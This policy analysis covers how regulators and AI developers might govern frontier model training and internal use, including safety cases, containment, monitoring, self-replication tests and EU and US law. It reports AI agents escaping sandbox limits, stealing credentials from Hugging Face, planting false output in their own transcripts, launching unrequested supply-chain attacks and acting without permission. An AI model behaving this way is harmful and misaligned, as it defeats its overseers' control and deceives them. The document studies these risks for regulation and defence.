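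The main claim in a case of this kind would be that continuing the run creates no unacceptable risk. A developer could support it by showing that training does not encourage misbehaviour, that a model which misbehaves anyway cannot escape, and that someone will notice and stop it in time. OpenAI's guidelines are divided in roughly this way, into alignment, containment and monitoring.

Most of the alignment work concerns what the grader rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants agents and people to check training tasks for flaws that a model could exploit, and wants graders to penalise attempts to do so. OpenAI also wants to keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, because giving graders access to it could teach the model to hide misbehaviour. Shah and colleagues saw the same danger in training on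 a monitor's verdicts.

Good results in tests are only part of the evidence that a model rarely misbehaves, and getting enough of them is difficult. To show with 95% confidence that a model oversteps in fewer than one task in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 tasks without a single case, because

(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.05

This assumes that the tasks are independent, that they resemble the ones that matter, and that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test. OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests, and to set limits that would block further progress. A clean record from a model that usually recognises the test would be much weaker evidence than one from 300,000 ordinary tasks.

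To test containment, OpenAI recommends using checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from partway through training, to attack the sandbox and everything around it. Training keeps changing the model, so evidence gathered before a run goes out of date during the run it is meant to justify. Any safety case for training therefore requires the developer to keep renewing the evidence, which tests with checkpoints help them do.

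Monitoring would have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour with few misses. If nobody responds to a serious alert within a set time, the system should pause the run automatically. Developers should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can overwrite them. Such records would have been useful in July, when agents planted false output in their own transcripts.

OpenAI also proposes rules about who approves a run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote the case must write a dissenting report on the case's weaknesses, and the training team must reply. Senior reviewers then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If something such as a newly discovered security flaw undermines the case, the company should be ready to pause every run that relies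 on it.

Giving each reviewer a veto is better than requiring a majority vote, because one worried person can stop a run. But all these reviewers work for the company and may share its reasons for wanting the run to proceed. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff. He thinks full adoption of OpenAI's guidelines would be a large improvement on current practice, but doubts it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

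One of his worries is that such a case addresses only the dangers it lists. OpenAI's experience in September supports him. One flaw its agents found was in Brotli, a common data compression tool. The maintainers had fixed the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A safety case written in August that dealt with every known vulnerability would have missed it. The best remedy is probably to include some measures that don't depend on knowing how the model will escape, such as cutting off the internet or shutting down the whole run.

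He would also count a model's attempt at something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. This seems right. If containment stops 99 attempts out of 100, a developer that counts only escapes will have one event to learn from instead of a hundred. By the time it has enough escapes to detect a trend, several may have harmed outsiders.

OpenAI has since adopted at least some of this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

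Some outside assessment has also begun. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will examine four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A regulator would want a training safety case to make claims like these, because evidence could count against each of them. For example, a single well-documented attempt at subversion could disprove the claim about internal use.

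### Three things behind the claim that risk grows with capability

People often say that loss-of-control risk scales with capability. The claim is easier to test if it is split into what a model could do, how often it tries, and how well the developer contains it. Adapting the formula for R4 gives

L ≈ n × a × b × h

where L is the expected harm from loss of control, n and h are again the number of tasks and the average harm, a is the share of tasks in which the model tries to overstep, and b is the chance that an attempt gets past containment. Greater capability can raise b and h. Better containment lowers b. Alignment mostly affects a.

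Hardly anyone would dispute that a more capable model could do more damage if it tried. But what matters to a regulator is whether L rises with capability, which depends on all of the factors together.

### What models could do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured whether models can carry out the steps needed to copy themselves and keep running without help, an ability that would matter greatly if a model escaped. Success rates on these self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

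AISI ran these tests in controlled settings, and they cover parts of the replication process. RepliBench, a set of such tests that AISI published in 2025, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new computers, and continuing to run there. A model that does well on the separate parts may still fail to combine them. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. At 5% per stage, it would do so about six times in a million, so gains on each stage can produce a much larger gain on the whole.

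Real conditions are also harder in ways a developer can control. For example, a strict limit on outgoing data would obstruct both a thief and a model trying to copy itself. AISI's figures are good evidence that models are acquiring the relevant skills quickly, but they are not an estimate of the chance that a model will escape from a well-secured company.

OpenAI's September exercise is in some ways more informative, because the agents attacked the company's real research environments. They found flaws that the engineers responsible for those systems had not known about. OpenAI had told them to look for flaws, so their success is evidence of their ability but not of whether they would have tried without instructions.

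### How often they try

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside the scope of its task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that the institute placed a pre-release version of the model in a fully simulated environment. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack without being asked, tampering with software that other people rely on in order to reach their systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model, did so in 6.3%.

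Astra's rate was more than four times as high, but its willingness to attack need not have risen that much. A run counts only if the model both tries the attack and manages to finish it:

completed attacks = share of runs in which it tries × chance of success

If both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, Sol succeeded in about 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, and the whole difference was due to skill. If both instead succeeded in three-quarters of their attempts, Sol tried in about 8% of runs and Astra in 39%. A regulator should ask AISI for the number of attempts as well as the number of completed attacks.

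The simulation has other limits. Nobody outside it could be harmed, and a model that suspects this may take risks it would avoid elsewhere, much as Mythos 5 did when it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The 29.2% rate also comes from situations that AISI designed, so it doesn't measure how often Astra would attack someone during ordinary tasks.

AISI switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers for the test. Models in training or internal testing often run without those classifiers, so the test is closer to the conditions that concern a regulator here than public use is. The result may overstate the danger from OpenAI's public product.

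Other comparisons between models give mixed results. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its alignment results came out worse than those of GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that the newer model was less honest about what it had or had not done, went ahead without asking users for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI treated it as a separate case from the model behind the September pause.

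The evidence from Anthropic's models is more mixed. Mythos 5.1 behaved better than its predecessors in some ways but not in others, and of the Anthropic models involved in break-ins, the newest was the one that stopped. None of these comparisons is controlled, because developers change the training data and the graders as well as the model's capability.

These examples suggest that a model's willingness to overstep depends heavily on what each round of training rewards and does not automatically rise with capability. That is encouraging because developers can change what they reward, but it also means they cannot assume that a new model will behave as well as the last one.

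### Whether alignment can keep up

A developer can argue that better alignment will offset greater capability. In the formula, the risk stays level if a falls as fast as the product of b and h rises. Suppose a new model is four times as likely as the old one to get past the same containment, and would do twice as much harm on average. To keep the risk the same over the same number of tasks, it would have to try one-eighth as often. If the developer also gave it ten times as many tasks, it would have to try one-eightieth as often per task.

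Anthropic's assessments are some evidence that the overall risk can remain modest even for very capable models. The company rated the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" and that from the later Claude Opus 5.5 as "low".

But Anthropic gave the newer model the higher risk rating, so whatever improvements it made between the two were not enough to keep its estimate at "very low". A regulator cannot tell from a verbal scale how large the increase was or which factor caused it, and Anthropic was rating its own model. The two ratings fit a slow rise in risk from a low starting point better than they fit the idea that alignment has fully kept up with capability.

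OpenAI also warned in September that progress in alignment might lag behind. In its November account, the company said that it relies heavily on sandboxing during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, go further and argue, according to InfoCom, that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. People who cannot follow what a system is doing cannot correct its mistakes or tell whether it is as well aligned as it appears, even though a fully aligned system would presumably cooperate with human control. The argument is speculative for current models, but it is a reason to doubt that alignment could replace the ability to inspect and stop a model, however good the test results were.

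### How well developers contain them

The same sandbox protects less against a model that is better at finding ways out. Earlier models gave up when they met one restriction, but OpenAI's long-running model was persistent and skilled enough to get around the same restriction after an hour of trying.

OpenAI reports that models can also become harder to monitor as they become more capable. This is partly because monitors often rely on the model's written reasoning. Even a simple monitor can flag a plan to cheat if the model writes it down, but otherwise the monitor has to infer the plan from the model's actions alone. OpenAI calls the ease of monitoring a model "monitorability" and tests for it during training. Altman and Brockman want monitorability to be the main criterion for letting a developer take a model past the first capability limit they propose.

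Developers can respond by strengthening containment. Removing live internet access from training closes many routes at once, including ones nobody has thought of. The new monitors are also a considerable commitment, using roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work they cover. OpenAI expects models to do most of this security work soon, including defending against other models, so that protection improves along with capability. This might work, but the defending models would need to be reliable, which is part of what the developer is trying to establish.

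The evidence from 2026 therefore supports only part of the claim that risk grows with capability. Models can do more as they become more capable, and the harm they could cause has probably increased too. How often they attempt harmful actions has risen in some comparisons and fallen in others, so a regulator has no rate of increase to apply to the next model. Containment depends on what the developer builds, and the developer has to keep improving it to keep it equally effective. A developer that has done nothing new since its last model should expect the risk to rise, and any claim to have held the risk steady needs recent evidence on both attempts and containment.

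### What training compute can predict

Training compute predicts the first of the three factors fairly well and the other two hardly at all. More pre-training compute generally makes a model better at predicting text, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable at other things. A common measure of this skill is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. At one in five it would have a perplexity of 5, so lower is better.

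OpenAI wants to base capability limits on perplexity combined with other evaluations. This has some advantages over counting operations, because perplexity measures what the model learned rather than how much computing the developer used, and it reflects better algorithms. But Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

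Neither compute nor perplexity would have identified the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for more RL runs and for later models. These models would all start with the same pre-training compute and base-model perplexity, but they might differ in whether they ask permission before using an outside tool. Total compute would rise with each RL run but would not show what the graders had rewarded.

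Compute is still useful for deciding which training runs deserve attention, and developers know it early enough for a law to require notice before training ends. A regulator could use a compute threshold to decide who must prepare a safety case. To judge the safety case, the regulator would need records of what models attempted during training, tests of whether the latest checkpoint can escape its training environment, and a log of how quickly people responded to monitor alerts.

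## What laws and company policies already require before or without release

Some laws already require developers to assess and secure a model during training. How much a law helps against theft, internal misuse or training accidents depends on when its duties begin, which of these dangers it covers, and whether safeguards or a restricted release reduce the duties. The EU has the strongest rules for models that a developer intends to sell, but it is unclear whether they apply to a model the developer keeps to itself. California and New York laws explicitly cover internal use, but they mostly require companies to describe what they do.

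### When duties begin in the EU

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the EU AI Act. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that doesn't follow them should expect a dispute.

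The Commission says a model's life cycle starts with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities. Smaller experiments beforehand do not count. All the provider's later work on the model, before or after release, belongs to the same life cycle. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers distil, compress and merge models in so many ways that it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

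Under this definition, a helpful-only version would normally count as the same model as the public version, because both come from one pre-training run. A provider that assessed only the public version would have met only part of its duty. For example, the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that took part in the break-in at Hugging Face had weaker safeguards than the public version. If OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, its duties for that model probably also cover the version it was testing during the break-in.

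Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout the life cycle. The Commission expects some measures to run continuously, and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Providers must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure throughout the life cycle, although the Act's recitals (explanatory statements that precede its articles) add the words "if appropriate". A developer might argue that a checkpoint from the first week of training is not worth stealing, but would struggle to argue this about one from the last week.

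A provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. Providers allocate computing power before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance. If the estimate exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations, the provider has two weeks to give notice. For example, if a provider settles on a plan for 2.3 × 10^25 operations one week before a 90-day run begins, its notice is due by the end of the first week of training, long before the model has any safeguards. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because later training can push the model over the threshold.

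According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In December 2026, the Commission can therefore already fine the provider of a new model, while providers of some older models still have several months to comply.

### Why safeguards do not change a model's class

A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission if it considers its model less capable than the training compute suggests. It can support its case with benchmark results, forecasts, or details such as the model's size and how the provider selected the training data. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard changes as the field advances.

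A provider might also concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. Under paragraph 40 of the European Commission's guidelines, the provider cannot keep the model out of the class by pointing to mitigations that it has introduced or plans to introduce.

The Act's definition of systemic risk ties the risk to a model's high-impact capabilities. A filter limits what a customer can get from the model but does not reduce those capabilities. The Commission therefore considers that a well-guarded model still poses systemic risks, and that its provider must keep assessing and mitigating them. The provider can use the filter as part of that mitigation.

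In the regulator's calculation, a model's class therefore depends on how much harm it could do without safeguards. The effectiveness of the safeguards, e, matters only when the Commission judges whether the provider has done enough. If a provider shows that its filters stop 95% of outside misuse, the Commission can accept this as good evidence of mitigation and still require the provider to secure the model's weights.

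Another good reason for this approach, which the Commission does not give, is that a provider could later weaken a filter that had taken its model out of the class. The duty to secure the weights might then resume only after a thief had made a copy. The Commission does require a provider to notify it again if the facts behind a successful argument change substantially. That may work for a model's capabilities, which usually take further training to change, but it would work badly for a filter that staff can switch off in an afternoon.

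Removing hazardous material from the training data is a less clear case, because it can change what the model knows. The Commission lists data curation among the details that may be relevant to a model's capabilities. But a model with no knowledge of dangerous viruses could still match the most advanced models at programming, so removing such material would rarely be enough to take a frontier model out of the class.

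Paragraph 40 does not mention restricted release by name, but limiting access is a way of mitigating risk, so the same reasoning should apply. A narrowly released model could still meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition refers to a model's "reach", and a developer could object that a model with a dozen customers has very little, but the definition also covers a model whose impact comes from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security.

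A model offered to only a few customers still counts as placed on the market. The Commission's examples include offering a model through an interface for other software, running it as a cloud service, and copying it onto a customer's own machines, and none of these has a minimum number of users. The Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. A developer that keeps its model out of the EU altogether has a better argument that the model is not on the market, because the Act's definition refers to the EU market.

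Safeguards can still affect how much a provider has to do. The Commission wants measures to be proportionate to the risk. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to demonstrate compliance, lets them define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. Kwon and Casper warn in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that a company could use this discretion to treat its internal systems as low-risk and protect them less.

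### Whether the EU Act covers a model that is never released

The AI Act's life-cycle rules clearly matter for a model that reaches the EU market, but it is much less clear whether the Act applies to a model that never does. Pistillo (2026) sets out the legal arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* and concludes that the Act arguably covers most internal use, but that the question is still open.

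The argument that the Act does not cover internal use rests mainly on its wording. The Act covers an AI system when a provider places it on the market or puts it into service, and putting into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use. For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 adds that the duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

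The strongest argument that the Act covers internal use comes from the same recital, which treats a model as being on the market once the provider has built it into its own AI system and put that system into service. A model needs tools, permissions and an interface to do useful work inside a company, and adding these makes it part of a system. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than reading "placing on the market" to cover any use in a business. He admits that the broader reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words and nearly erases the distinction between the Act's two terms.

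He also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act covered internal systems but not those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate a company's simpler tools but not its most capable ones. Legislators could have intended this, since they generally placed lighter duties on models than on some systems, but it would be an odd result for a law meant to address systemic risk.

Pistillo's main argument relies on one sentence of Recital 97, and he mentions the sentence that exempts purely internal processes only in a footnote. The two sentences can be read together to mean that a model in an internal system counts as being on the market unless its work is purely internal, inessential to any product and harmless to people's rights. The Commission seems to roughly agree, because its list of examples includes a model used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for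 others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

Much then depends on what "essential" means. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, so a regulator could argue that the version its engineers use is essential to the service the company sells. Anthropic could answer that its engineers could work without it, only more slowly. It is harder to argue that the Act covers a model that only does research on future models, since no current customer depends on it. The Act could cover Anthropic's internal Model 2 or not, depending on what the staff do with it.

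The Act has two further exceptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, which Recital 25 distinguishes from research aimed at products. Pistillo draws the boundary by analogy with EU chemicals law, which separates scientific from product research partly by scale (under one tonne a year, in controlled conditions) and partly by purpose. The exemption would then cover a model that researchers train to behave badly so that they can study the fault, but not one that improves the training of commercial models.

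The analogy helps with the question of purpose but is weaker on scale. Pistillo himself points out that the Large Hadron Collider is both scientific and enormous. Purpose can also be hard to determine, because a company may use a discovery from basic research in its next product. Still, automating the development of a company's own commercial models looks much more like product research than like science for its own sake.

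Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model into service or on the market. So even if Pistillo is right about internal use, the Act might not apply at any point in the training of a model that the company never plans to sell. This exemption may have covered the research models that OpenAI trained in May and June 2026. OpenAI would have had duties from the start of pre-training for a similar model intended for customers, although both models could do the same damage during training.

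Whether a developer must notify the Commission may also depend on the developer's intentions. The Commission's FAQ refers to notifying it of models "to be placed on the EU market", so a company that says it has no such plans could claim that it owes no notice, then change its mind after training. The guidelines do not explain how a regulator should deal with this.

Whether the Act applies may also depend on where the company uses the model. Putting a system into service means supplying it in the EU, so an American company that confines an internal model to its American staff may be outside the Act. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if staff in an EU office use the system or receive its output. Until a court decides these points, a regulator has a reasonable case that the Act covers an internal model that supports a product in the EU, but a fairly weak case that it covers a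 model that staff use only for research and only in California.

### What US laws ask of developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if they have not released it. Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risks from internal use, such as a model getting around oversight. The framework must also describe how the company secures unreleased weights.

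SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One such kind is a model evading the control of its developer or user (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, a loss in the value of equity does not count as property damage. A $10 billion fall in a company's share value after the theft of its best model would therefore not meet the definition by itself.

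Large developers must also review whether their mitigations are adequate when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". They send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The law does not define "extensively", so a company whose staff use a model every day for six months might still call the work testing, and a regulator would have no set number of users or hours to cite in response.

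SB 53 counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party, so a developer that gives access to even one vetted customer must generally publish a transparency report. If nobody outside the company can use the model, the developer does not have to publish this report, but it must still cover internal use in its framework and its confidential summaries. These duties apply even if the model has strong filters.

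According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, an earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use reports public, until companies opposed it. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told the publication that the laws require companies to publish more about their safety practices but set no minimum standard for them. This is a fair criticism, but a regulator can still compare a company's written commitments with what it did.

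New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text on internal use. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Large developers will have to file a statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. This helps the state identify the companies it regulates, but not their models. The legislature also says it intends developers to take due care in development as well as deployment, in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

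According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold, and a smaller share for most frontier developers, whose revenue is far higher.

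Illinois's SB 315, which had been signed into law by the summer of 2026, also mentions internal use. From January 2028 it will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans. According to Transformer, the auditors will not have to judge whether the plans are any good.

A federal bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models for dangers that include scheming and loss of control. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a model without complying. But Kwon and Casper point out that the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. The ban would therefore not apply to a model that stays inside the company, even if evaluators found it dangerous.

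| Law | Status in December 2026 | If only vetted partners can use the model | If only the company can use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Duties remain if the partners are in the EU | Coverage unsettled |
| California SB 53 | In force | Duties remain, including a public report on the model | No public report, but internal use still in the framework and confidential summaries |
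| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus registration |
| Federal proposal | Not law | Ban on non-compliant deployment would apply | Duty to hand over material would apply, but not the ban |

China's draft export rules of October 2026 distinguish selling access to a model from transferring the model itself. The distinction makes sense for a regulator concerned about theft, because only the transfer cannot be undone.

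### When a company must report an incident

California sets a high threshold for reporting safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are loss of control and unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a model's weights, and these count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A large developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

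Suppose someone copies a model's weights in March, the developer notices in April, and the thief uses the model in an attack that injures someone in December. Under SB 53, the theft does not become a reportable incident until December, and even then the developer may never learn that the attacker used its model. The law therefore does little to improve the public record of weight thefts.

The statute's fourth kind of incident requires no injury. A developer must report a model that uses deception to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This could cover some serious cases of misbehaviour by models in internal use, but a company could dispute whether each condition was met.

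OpenAI's agents stole credentials and private data from Hugging Face, but the public record shows no injuries. Mackenzie Arnold, a legal researcher quoted in Transformer, concluded that the theft "(seemingly) wouldn't qualify as a reportable incident" under SB 53, RAISE or SB 315. He called it perhaps the most striking AI security incident so far and thought a reporting threshold this high would exclude almost everything.

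Arnold is probably right about the parts of the law that depend on injury, but the provision on deception is less clear. OpenAI's agents planted false output in the records of their own actions during a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. A regulator could argue that this was an attempt to subvert monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents acted mostly to get higher scores, rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The word "seemingly" is therefore appropriate, and OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument for saying nothing.

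A high reporting threshold helps a state office with few staff avoid missing an important report among thousands of trivial ones, since companies see minor misbehaviour all the time. But weight theft is, as far as anyone knows, too rare for reports of it to overwhelm the office. A developer can also tell that the theft of a frontier model is serious without waiting for an injury.

New York will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and IRMI notes that each report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. A shorter deadline does not help if an event falls outside the definition of an incident. The EU's Code of Practice has a wider scope. According to Kwon and Casper, it requires providers to report serious cybersecurity breaches across a model's life cycle, even if they never release the model. But the Code applies only to models that the Act covers,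 so the dispute about internal use affects incident reports too.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, RAISE and the federal proposal in January 2026, and found three gaps in how they treat internal use. One is unclear scope. Their examples are the EU's research exemptions, the undefined word "extensively" in the state laws and the narrow federal definition of deployment. In each case, a company can use a powerful model for important work and still argue that some or all of the duties do not apply.

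They also found that the rules are poorly suited to systems that keep changing. A company usually gives customers a fairly stable version of its product, but it can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools and make several variants of it. The EU's Code requires a new assessment when capabilities change materially, while the state laws combine regular reports with triggers that the company defines. Under both, the company decides which changes are important.

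Small changes can add up quickly. If each of 60 updates makes a model 1% better at finding security flaws, the combined improvement is

1.01^60 ≈ 1.82

or 82%. A company that reassesses its model only after a single update of 5% or more would never do so. These figures are invented, but the problem is easy to avoid by comparing each version with the last one that the company fully assessed, rather than with the previous day's.

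The third gap is that outsiders have little information about internal use. Regulators may have the power to demand documents, but they first need to know that a model exists and that the law covers it, and often only the company can tell them. In the EU, providers must give the Commission detailed reports on models they place on the market, but for a purely internal model, the Commission would mainly see a general description of the company's safety processes.

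Kwon and Casper worked mostly from the text of the laws, so they show how a company could avoid oversight, not that any company has done so. Their point about information needs a small qualification because the break-in at Hugging Face showed that outsiders can sometimes learn about internal use from the damage it causes, though that is later than a regulator would want.

### What companies have promised

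Companies' own policies can apply before release even where the law does not. Pistillo describes thresholds in the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for models that can speed up AI research or do it by themselves. A model can reach any of these thresholds before it has customers. Anthropic's framework, for example, had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Google DeepMind had separate thresholds for accelerating research and for automating a whole team's work.

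The consequences of reaching a threshold vary. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. A model can therefore be quite dangerous before the framework requires safeguards during its development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework extends the safety reviews it conducts before public launches to large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI research thresholds. OpenAI later took a similar step by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use.

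However, a company can change its own policy. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A regulator that had lightened a legal duty because of that pledge would have had to revisit the decision.

California partly addresses this by allowing its attorney general to seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. But developers still decide most of what their frameworks contain, so the threat of penalties also gives them a reason to make vaguer commitments.

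The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Such controls could cover training and internal use as well as released products.

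## Sorting obligations into fixed and adjustable

Existing laws are inconsistent about which duties still apply when a developer restricts release. California, for example, doesn't require the public report for a model that stays inside the company but still requires the confidential summaries. A regulator with some discretion needs a general way to decide which duties it can lighten.

### The test

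A duty should stay fixed if the risk it addresses does not change when a developer adds a safeguard or narrows release. If the developer can show that these measures reduce the risk, the duty is adjustable, and the regulator can lighten it roughly in proportion.

In an invented example, a public model has 60 units of expected harm from outside misuse and 20 from weight theft before any safeguards. If better security halves the risk of theft, it prevents 10 units of harm regardless of how well the filters work or how many customers the model has. If a duty to test the filters leads the developer to improve them, so that they stop 90% of outside misuse instead of 80%, the testing prevents 6 units. It would prevent none if nobody outside the company could use the model. Weight security is therefore a fixed obligation, and filter testing is an adjustable one.

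Notices, incident reports and outside audits prevent little harm directly. The regulator learns from them about several routes to harm at once, so they should stay fixed as long as safeguards leave any of those routes unaffected. The required contents of a report can still vary.

The test should disregard small reductions in risk. Restricting release may reduce the risk of theft slightly, because the developer can run the model on fewer machines. If every small reduction led to a lighter duty, hardly any duty would stay fixed. It is simpler to hold the developer to the same standard and let it keep the savings, since three copies of the weights are cheaper to protect than 300.

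Restricting a model's release can also increase the risk from internal use. A company that keeps a model from customers may give it more internal work, so a regulator should not relax monitoring of internal agents in exchange for a restricted release.

### Capability tests before mitigations

A regulator needs to know what a model could do without its safeguards to decide how demanding the fixed duties should be. Capability tests run before mitigations are applied measure this, usually on a helpful-only version of the model, while tests run afterward measure how well the released version resists misuse.

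Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should have to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies. They found that companies rarely tested models both before and after mitigation, did not use standard methods, and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of this research, compares four then-current models. The researchers had no access to versions without mitigations, so they estimated each model's knowledge from chemistry questions mild enough for it to answer. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often the model complied.

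| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | Under 15% |

A thief who trained away the refusals would learn more chemistry from o1 than from Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a regulator that saw only the right-hand column would treat the two models alike. The researchers concluded that o1 appeared safe to offer through a controlled service if OpenAI kept its weights secure. They stress that this was a demonstration with arbitrary thresholds rather than a formal safety evaluation, and answering chemistry questions is far from making a weapon. The example still shows why a good refusal rate should not reduce a developer's security obligations.

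The result before mitigations can therefore determine how well the developer must protect the weights and how closely it must watch internal use, while the result after mitigations affects what it may offer customers. The European Commission already follows part of this approach, since it does not let mitigations take a model out of the systemic-risk class.

Because a low score on these capability tests brings lighter duties, developers have a reason to test badly. One remedy in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* is to let government AI security institutes test the unmitigated version themselves, under strict security protocols. That version is an attractive target for thieves, but developers make helpful-only models for their own research anyway, so requiring tests of it adds less danger than it might seem to.

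### One model under four release modes

Suppose a company trains a model called Kestrel with 3 × 10^25 operations. Tests run before mitigations were added show that Kestrel can find and exploit serious software flaws, but that its knowledge of biology is ordinary. About 2,000 employees use it to write code and run experiments. The company has not decided how to release Kestrel and asks the regulator how its duties would depend on that decision.

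| Duty | Open weights | Public service | Selected partners only | Inside the company only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the regulator | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Weight security | Full until publication, then for unpublished versions | Full | Full | Full |
| Capability tests before mitigations | Full, before publication | Full | Full | Full |
| Risk assessment before internal use | Full | Full | Full | Full |
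| Monitoring of internal agents | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Incident reporting | Internal incidents, and outside ones the company learns of | Internal and customer incidents | Internal and partner incidents | Internal incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Outside audit | Internal controls and the decision to publish | Internal controls and public safeguards | Internal controls and vetting | Internal controls |
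| Tests of misuse safeguards | How easily users can remove refusals | Refusals, filters and account checks | Vetting and any filters that remain | None for customers |
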